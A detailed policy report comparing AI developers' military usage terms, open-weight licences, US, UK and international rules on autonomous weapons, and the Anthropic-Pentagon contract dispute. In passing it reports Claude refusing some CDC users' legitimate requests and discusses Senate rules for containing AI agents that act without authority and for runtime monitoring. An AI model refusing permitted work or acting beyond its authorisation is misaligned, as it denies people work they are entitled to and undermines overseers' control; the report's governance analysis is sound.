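Similarly worded policies can have quite different effects on work with power grids. Anthropic's infrastructure clause protects grids from attack, and an electricity company may let Claude control equipment if the company meets the conditions for machines. OpenAI requires a person to review high-stakes actions. Mistral bars any content about running a power grid, so an engineer who uses its chatbot to plan routine maintenance could be in breach.

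The clauses on war differ in the same way. Meta and Mistral exclude all military activity, so an army clerk who uses their models to summarise a supply report breaks their rules, read literally. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude work on weapons, which does not rule out other military work, although OpenAI wants to approve national security uses first.

xAI names only weapons of mass destruction, in the same words as in xAI (2025), its policy of January 2025. Conventional weapons could still fall under its ban on "critically harming" human life. Taken at face value, that ban covers every weapon that works, and it's hard to tell how much of it the company would apply to a lawful army. xAI has since added a ban on high-stakes automated decisions that affect someone's safety, but in a list of ways to break the law, so a customer could argue that it covers only unlawful decisions.

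Mistral's ban on military content has little effect on armed forces, because the policy does not apply to models that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure, or to Mistral's open models. The company has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, and defence brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", because a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to make them than a supplier.

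Mistral AI's additional terms for customer-hosted products still require users of its audio models to follow the usage policy. The clause is probably aimed at voice cloning, but its literal wording would also stop an army from using a Mistral voice model on its own servers for anything to do with war, unless the army's contract overrides it.

### How the bans changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. (Mistral's current ban uses almost the same phrase.) The revised policy kept a rule against using OpenAI's service to "develop or use weapons" but dropped the wider ban. In its changelog, OpenAI says the revision made its policies clearer and more specific to each service.

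Critics doubted this. *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of ban on use of ChatGPT*, an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noted that OpenAI had not announced the deletion and that the old wording seemed to rule out very lucrative work for the Pentagon. The critics have a point, because "military and warfare" left less room for argument than the text that replaced it. Sumability's brief news digest, *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, gives a better reason for the change, which is that OpenAI wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure. An exception for cyber defence would have allowed that work without removing the general ban.

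Later in 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors, allowing them to use Llama for national security work while its policy continued to prohibit military use. TechRadar's *Meta will now work with government agencies to develop military applications* lists Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle among the partners. Meta justified the decision by citing practical benefits, most of them unrelated to combat. Oracle, for example, was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* adds logistics and the tracking of terrorist finances.

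TechRadar contrasted the offer with Meta's ban and reported that researchers had found evidence of Chinese defence work with Llama. If so, the ban mainly restricted the users most likely to comply with it. That is a fair argument for the exception, though it also suggests that the ban had little effect. Other government agencies can ask Meta for permission to use Llama in ways its policy prohibits.

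In February 2025 Google removed a list of four "applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. AllSides' *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) lists them as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. Weatherbed reported in The Verge that Google gave a "complex geopolitical landscape" as its reason. AFP reported that some Google DeepMind staff have since protested against sales to Israeli and US forces.

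The pledge limited what Google would build. The company's prohibited use policy, which limits what customers do, had no weapons clause to take the pledge's place. Google had rewritten the policy only two months earlier, and described the rewrite in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* as simpler language with no new rules.

Some later changes have tightened the rules. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic's weapons clause in April 2026 covered systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", the means of delivering weapons, and attempts to get round controls on acquiring them. The November version adds targeting, fire control and the arming of drones.

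OpenAI has moved towards a system of approvals. In July 2026 it published principles for national security work, and it explains its reasons in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI argues that elected institutions should settle the most consequential questions about AI in government, and that democracies need advanced AI if authoritarian states are going to have it. The principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They do not exclude offensive military operations, because OpenAI considers the line between offence and defence too dependent on context.

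OpenAI decides which governments and uses to approve, although it writes that a small group of private actors should not decide how governments use AI. These positions are compatible, since a company can decline to sell something without governing anybody. The secrecy of the approvals is harder to defend. OpenAI compares its approvals to common law, in which each decision helps to clarify the rules for the next. But courts publish their decisions, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, so outsiders can read its principles but not find out how it has applied them.

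### Restrictions in open-weight licences

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* makes the acceptable use policy part of the licence, so anyone who uses the model for a prohibited purpose breaches the licence. Chae and colleagues compared the terms of five well-known model families and found that other developers arrange this differently.

| Model | Where the restrictions are | Restrictions listed besides harm, illegality and deceit | What the developer may do about a breach |
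|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | In the licence | Failure to disclose, some third-party tools | End the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | In a policy that belongs to the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restrict use |
| DeepSeek | In an attachment to the licence | Military use, personal data, automated decisions, discrimination, exploitation | Restrict use |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | In a separate policy that the model cards do not mention | High-risk uses, platform abuse, protection of minors | Issue warnings, remove content or take other steps |
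| Stable Diffusion (an image generator) | In a "responsible AI" licence | Personal data, automated decisions, medical and legal uses, discrimination, exploitation | Restrict use |

Meta and DeepSeek both ban military use of their models, although the comparison lists it separately only for DeepSeek. Meta puts its ban for Llama under activities that risk death or injury, so Chae and colleagues presumably counted it as harm.

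Some DeepSeek models do not have the military clause either. DeepSeek released R1, a full model, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, although Chae and colleagues write that DeepSeek applies its own licence to its full models. DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which are smaller and were trained on a larger model's output, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of the model they started from. A distilled model that started from Llama is therefore subject to Meta's military ban. An integrator has to read the licences of both the exact release and its base model.

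Meta's Llama 4 policy covers only Llama 4, so it does not apply to Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model outside the Llama family that Meta now also offers.

Most popular open-weight models have no such restrictions in their licences. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 307 use permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the work, and lists all the conditions for passing it on. A developer who publishes a separate list of prohibited uses is trying to take back part of what the licence already granted. Qwen does this, and its models make up nearly a fifth of the 500.

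Open-source licences deliberately omit restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves them, does not accept a licence that restricts use in any particular field, including war.

A separate policy may fail in court for other reasons. American judges have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. It is also doubtful whether copyright protects a model's weights, because copyright requires a human author. If it does not, a licence based on copyright would have little legal basis. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that also covers other legal rights and attaches the usage policy as an exhibit. This would make the restrictions easier to enforce, although a developer would still have to discover the breach.

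The simplest course for a defence company that wants to stay within the law is to choose a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which does not prohibit military use. A military ban in one developer's licence may therefore affect which model a weapon uses more often than whether it uses AI.

### Ranking targets for a human to approve

Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to read drone and patrol reports, list the enemy vehicles in them and rank the vehicles by military value. An officer approves or rejects each target before anybody fires. The Pentagon would not class this system as an autonomous weapon.

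Anthropic's public policy almost certainly forbids using its models to rank targets, even with an officer's approval. The policy bars customers from developing or operating software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting", and ranking targets is part of targeting. Human review is a condition for the uses that Anthropic allows and does not exempt prohibited ones. A lawyer could argue that a planning tool in a headquarters does not operate a weapon. That argument would have been stronger under the April 2026 wording, which did not mention targeting.

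OpenAI's text establishes only that the headquarters must ask for approval first. OpenAI bars the "use" of weapons and any national security purpose without its approval, but it can grant exceptions to both rules. It also bars high-stakes automation without human review, a rule that OpenAI (2026) described as long-standing in a statement published by Amnesty. The officer's involvement seems to satisfy this rule.

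Approval then depends on the principles, under which targeting is "not categorically disallowed" but needs "heightened scrutiny" if the system automates a substantial part of it. OpenAI's reviewers should consider the system's role, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. They also have to ask whether the officer's judgement is real or only formal. An officer who has to assess 200 vehicles an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is probably too little, but OpenAI sets no minimum time. It also requires AI to be reliable enough for the purpose but doesn't give an error rate. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions.

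The principles might even allow the headquarters to drop the individual approvals. In OpenAI's view, people can exercise appropriate judgement without deciding on every action, as long as they make informed choices about the type of target, duration, area and other constraints. The company's agreement with the Pentagon is stricter, since it rules out directing autonomous weapons.

Mistral AI bars the use of its models for target lists on its own platform, under the heading "military and warfare". There is some doubt about whether the ban covers an army, because the phrase appears among examples of illegal activity and an army would argue that its planning is lawful. The policy does not apply if the army runs the same model on its own servers, so a headquarters can use it there for target lists.

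Anthropic's wording is harder to apply to a tool that only fills in a form with the place, time and type of each vehicle in a patrol report, and ranks nothing. The tool operates no weapon, but if the completed forms go straight to an artillery unit, it has done part of the targeting. Anthropic also bars "battlefield management", though only as an example of tracking "a person or their property" without consent, and a tank belongs to an army, not a person. The clause could cover all software that follows events on a battlefield, or only software that follows individuals. An integrator would need a written answer from Anthropic on whether the tool is allowed before building it.

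## Limits that governments set on military AI

Some suppliers leave the choice of military uses to the customer. Mistral AI's chief executive does so on principle, and a developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 has no say in how it is used afterwards. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows, is in much the same position. The remaining limits are those that governments set in internal directives, statutes and treaties.

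Most government limits on military AI are conditions rather than bans. No American statute, Pentagon policy or treaty prohibits fully autonomous weapons as a class. The main American rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, lets the armed forces build and use such weapons if they follow certain steps.

### The weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The first version of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had the same exclusions.

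Some weapons that the directive covers are exempt from its strictest step, a review by senior officials.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies at a vehicle the pilot has clicked on | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Yes | No |
| Drone that chooses enemy radars and jams them | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks the artillery it finds | Yes | Yes, twice |
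| Software agent that breaks into an enemy network | No | No |
| Language model that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |

The exemption for the ship's gun makes sense because a missile leaves the crew only a few seconds to react, the gun fires at objects rather than people, and the crew can switch it off.

The last row shows a bigger gap. The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a chat model used in a headquarters, even if an artillery unit fires at the targets the model lists. A drone has to go through senior review and the chat model does not, even though an officer who approves 200 targets an hour from the model's list may exercise less judgement than a commander who launches the drone over an empty desert.

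### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or when someone must exercise it.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander could study an area, decide to send in a drone, and leave it to select and attack targets there without further approval.

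Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without making it clearer. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* makes the same criticism. The department has a reasonable case for some flexibility, since a rule strict enough for a drone that searches for targets over a town would make missile defence impossible. But it could have kept that flexibility by writing separate rules for each. Without them, reviewers have no stated minimum standard for rejecting a design.

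If a commander's judgement comes before the launch, it depends heavily on what the commander knows about the weapon. A commander of any rank who has only basic information about the weapon can't exercise much judgement.

### Testing, senior review and waivers

Every weapon under the directive must be tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link may continue towards the target its operator chose, but may not select a new one.

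These are operating limits in the engineering sense, with a boundary and a fallback, but the directive sets no reliability threshold. According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must have shown "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability", but the summary gives no failure rate for any class of weapon. Aviation regulators settled on such figures decades ago, and the Pentagon could at least require each programme to state its own.

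Changes to a fielded weapon require new testing to check that its safety features still work. This requirement should apply to a retrained target recogniser, although the directive does not specify how much of the earlier evidence a programme may reuse.

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before use.

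The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review. A weapon is also most likely to reach the front with little testing when the need is urgent.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still disclosing little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

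The Pentagon does not always follow its other AI guidance closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that weapons and other AI projects sometimes departed from the guidance. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. This does not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of compliance as well as the policy.

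### A policy that the Pentagon can rewrite

Directive 3000.09 is an instruction from the department's leaders to their staff. The leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress, and the president can order them to do so.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum also ordered a review every year after that to keep up with what AI systems can do.

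Annual review is sensible in itself, because models change quickly and the policy went about ten years between its first two versions. Just Security argued in July that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The worry is how the policy will change. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

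NSPM-11 also bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship, for building in ideological bias or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. It would not address Amodei's objection to mass surveillance, which concerns records that the government can lawfully buy.

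A supplier that accepts a Pentagon contract because Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons is relying on a text that the Pentagon can revise. If the contract only cites the directive, the limit can change with each revision. Naming the January 2023 version in the contract, or copying in its requirements, would hold the Pentagon to the terms both sides had in mind.

### What Congress has already required

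The US Congress has mostly asked for information about military AI. It does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill it passes every year.

| NDAA | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields, including those with waivers |
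| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver |

The waiver notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, in unclassified form. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated, so a temporary exception could continue for years. Under these laws, the committees cannot block a waiver or a revision, but they learn of it in time to object, hold a hearing or respond in next year's bill.

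Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law covers more than weapons, so it may apply to the language models that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and ethics, and include a process for approving each use. The level of assessment depends on the risk of the final use, which is similar to what Khlaaf recommends for general-purpose models.

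The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Several generations of models will have been released and replaced by then. Congress set no performance minimum. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems still in research or testing, so a targeting tool with 40 users would not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how far the framework applies to smaller systems. This gap matters because the smallest user groups may have the most dangerous tools.

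### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Section 1647 covers policy for autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what the committee's text would require. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attaches conditions that an inspector could check:

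- operators can supervise the system and receive enough data to do so
- they can intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The text would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Most of it follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. It also includes large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly wanted to keep authority over lethal force with people, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

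The committee endorsed autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only outright ban would stop AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden.

The condition on supervision could matter most in practice. A drone that keeps choosing targets after jamming cuts its radio would break the rule if "can supervise" means that the operator must have a working link during the attack, but would comply if it only means that the designers must include a link. The record-keeping rule has a similar difficulty, because a neural network has no readable chain of reasoning to store. A useful record would contain the images, the model's score for each object and the model version, so that investigators could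 rerun the decision.

The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The same year's budget request cuts that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the new testing is likely to produce either long delays or weak evidence.

Two other sections deal with software in use. Section 1642 would require binding security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. The standards would cover what an agent may do, which data it may access, when someone can revoke its permissions, and how staff contain an agent that acts without authority. Section 1645 would have the department report on how well it can monitor AI systems in real time (runtime monitoring) for manipulation, malfunction or unintended behaviour.

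### The House text and the December bill

The House draft from the summer was looser than the Senate text. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Those procedures would help to establish who was responsible for a bad strike, but the Senate text does more to prevent one. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

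According to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, both drafts show lawmakers trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued that the final Act should include strong limits. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law, keep some power to waive it, and let the provision expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it. An expiry date would guard against outdated rules but would also give opponents a regular chance to let the limits lapse.

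The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the House Rules Committee posted in December, renumbers provisions from the Senate draft. The text is dated 8 December and did not yet have a bill number when posted. For example, the Senate's section 211, on an alternative route for testing new equipment, is section 218 in the December text. The Senate draft's section numbers are therefore unreliable for finding the autonomous-weapons rules.

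Several sections of the December text relate to testing and autonomy. Section 212 covers the leadership of the operational test office and access to its annual reports, section 226 covers autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and section 234 covers a trial of data security tools for AI systems. None of these sections sets a general rule on who may decide to use force.

A provision that a committee approves in June can still be dropped before the final Act. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported on 9 December that the bill no longer contained provisions to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely. The bill was still not law on that date, so the Senate committee's conditions on human oversight and its nuclear ban did not bind the Pentagon.

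### The British approach

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. It covers models that plan deliveries as well as models that find targets, so it also covers a language model used in a headquarters, which probably falls outside Directive 3000.09.

The team that plans, buys or builds a system must define the conditions in which it will work, set performance targets for each, and gather evidence that the system meets them. Each main branch of the ministry needs a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees the assessment of ethical risks. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and the most serious cases go to ministers. Teams record the risks and how they dealt with them.

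The British policy, JSP 936, suits general-purpose models better than the American one because it requires a separate assessment for each new use of an existing model. The American senior review depends on whether a weapon is autonomous, which is a poor guide to risk when the software only advises. But JSP 936 lets the people who want a system choose the threshold. It is also an internal policy, so the ministry can revise it, and the public rarely sees the assessments made under it.

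### Legal review and the "normal use" of a weapon

International law obliges many states to examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a member, and military lawyers at the defence ministry carry out its reviews. Although the United States is not a member, its own policy requires a legal review of new weapons.

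The lawyers ask whether the weapon is a banned type, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. They can't consider every possible misuse, since a soldier could aim any rifle at a civilian. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross therefore bases the review on the normal use that the state expects at the time.

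The description of an autonomous drone's normal use has to include most of its operating limits. With a specificity of 99%, the drone that searches for artillery might make hardly any wrongful attacks over open desert, where there are few vehicles. Over farmland at harvest time, it would encounter hundreds of tractors and attack several of them. Lawyers could approve the drone for the first setting and refuse it for the second, but they would have no basis for either decision if the file said only "for use against artillery".

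A review can turn an engineer's operational design domain into a legal limit, provided that the crew receives the review's conditions as orders. The review must be repeated when the normal use changes, such as when the drone is moved from desert to farmland, and possibly when its target recogniser is retrained.

Article 36 reviews are poorly suited to general-purpose models. A language model has no single normal use, and a state may not regard a planning assistant as a weapon, means or method of warfare. It is better to review the particular use, such as ranking targets for an officer's approval, along with the form, the data and the time allowed for each decision. However, Article 36 does not say who should carry out the review or require a state to publish the result, so other governments cannot reliably find out whether the review was careful or took place at all.

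### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Many of the proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and set limits on the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross published an influential proposal for limits on autonomous weapons in 2021. It would ban those whose effects people cannot predict well enough and those that target human beings. The table compares its other limits with Directive 3000.09.

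| Subject | Red Cross proposal | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | No general list |
| Duration and area | Limits on both, and on the scale of use | Must match the commander's intentions |
| Setting | No civilians or civilian objects present | Follow the law of war |
| Human role | Supervise, intervene in time and switch off | "Appropriate levels" of judgement |

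The limits on duration and area are practical because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. A drone that searches for ten minutes will probably find the scene its commander studied, but after two days a column of refugees may have moved into the area. A drone also sees fewer objects in a shorter search, so at a given specificity it makes fewer wrongful attacks.

The rule on civilians is the hardest for armed forces to accept, because most wars are fought partly in towns. Supporters of the rule answer that the machines are most likely to make mistakes in towns. Opponents can reply that a more accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened crew. That is possible, but the comparison requires test results from similar streets, and no government has published them for a fully autonomous weapon.

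On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

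Even a non-binding text could give armies a common list of what to specify before launch: the target, the area, the time and the person who can stop the attack. A state could add that list to its weapons reviews without waiting for a treaty, but it could also drop the list as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09.

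## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and the Anthropic court cases

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, so a supplier that wants a lasting limit on the use of its AI models needs to put it in a contract, which neither side can normally change alone. The Pentagon must first agree to the limit, however, and in January 2026 it told its staff to stop accepting such limits from AI suppliers. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since issued opposing rulings on that decision.

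### What Claude's military terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the terms of use in her 27 August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

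Anthropic's usage policy for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

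The arrangement caused little trouble at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude refused some government users' requests, including some in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

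### The "any lawful use" instruction

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended this demand to all suppliers. He ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for buying AI services, in the same strategy memo that played down the risks of "imperfect alignment".

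Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, so the gap between the two sides was narrow.

| Use | Military terms, January 2026 | Anthropic's offer | "Any lawful use" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
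| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
| Uses under the other restrictions | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Allowed if lawful |

The offer went well beyond Anthropic's public policy. It would probably have let a headquarters use Claude to rank targets for an officer to approve, because a person would still decide on each attack.

### The negotiation

Between December and early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei made the same reliability argument about lethal autonomous warfare that he later made in public. He also wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

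The warning about over-collection is a claim about performance, so testers could check it by giving the model a search with a defined scope and counting the records it gathered outside that scope. The argument about the law would still apply if the model passed.

In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. But Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Given both reasons, a customer cannot tell whether Anthropic would ever lift the limits if its models improved.

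The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having any say. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that month that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

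The department's best reason to object to a ban on both uses, even if it wanted neither, is that somebody has to interpret the ban. An agency that searches foreign messages will collect some that Americans wrote, and it is unclear how many would amount to "mass surveillance". It is also unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a defensive system that fires before anyone has time to approve the shot. A commander would have to guess during an operation how the supplier interprets these terms. Precise definitions would have reduced this problem while keeping the limits in place.

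Accused of seeking a veto, Anthropic replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. A ban agreed in advance differs from a veto because planners know about it before they choose a tool.

Exceptions make that difference less clear. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to the two bans at a meeting on 4 December. By his account, the department would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception. He made the declaration on 24 March, after the dispute had reached court. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

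If Michael's account is right, an offer that Anthropic may have meant as flexibility made its terms harder for the Pentagon to accept. A military that can plan around a fixed ban can't do the same with a phone call whose outcome is unknown. The two sides could have written the exceptions into the contract, such as defence against incoming missiles, with a duty to report each use afterwards.

The Pentagon also pointed to a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the later appeals ruling, says press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether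 Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude. The record before Judge Lin does not establish whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job.

### The deadline and the designation

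At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

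Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would prevent a caterer at an army base from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

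An analysis in Just Security argued that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his legal authority. The law he relied on lets him keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems but not forbid private companies from dealing with each other. The government later conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for the wider ban.

Michael set out the formal reasons after the announcement, in a four-page memo completed on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

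Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that Hegseth used two statutes. One is section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers information technology more broadly. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review decisions under section 4713, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

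Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

### What the other suppliers accepted
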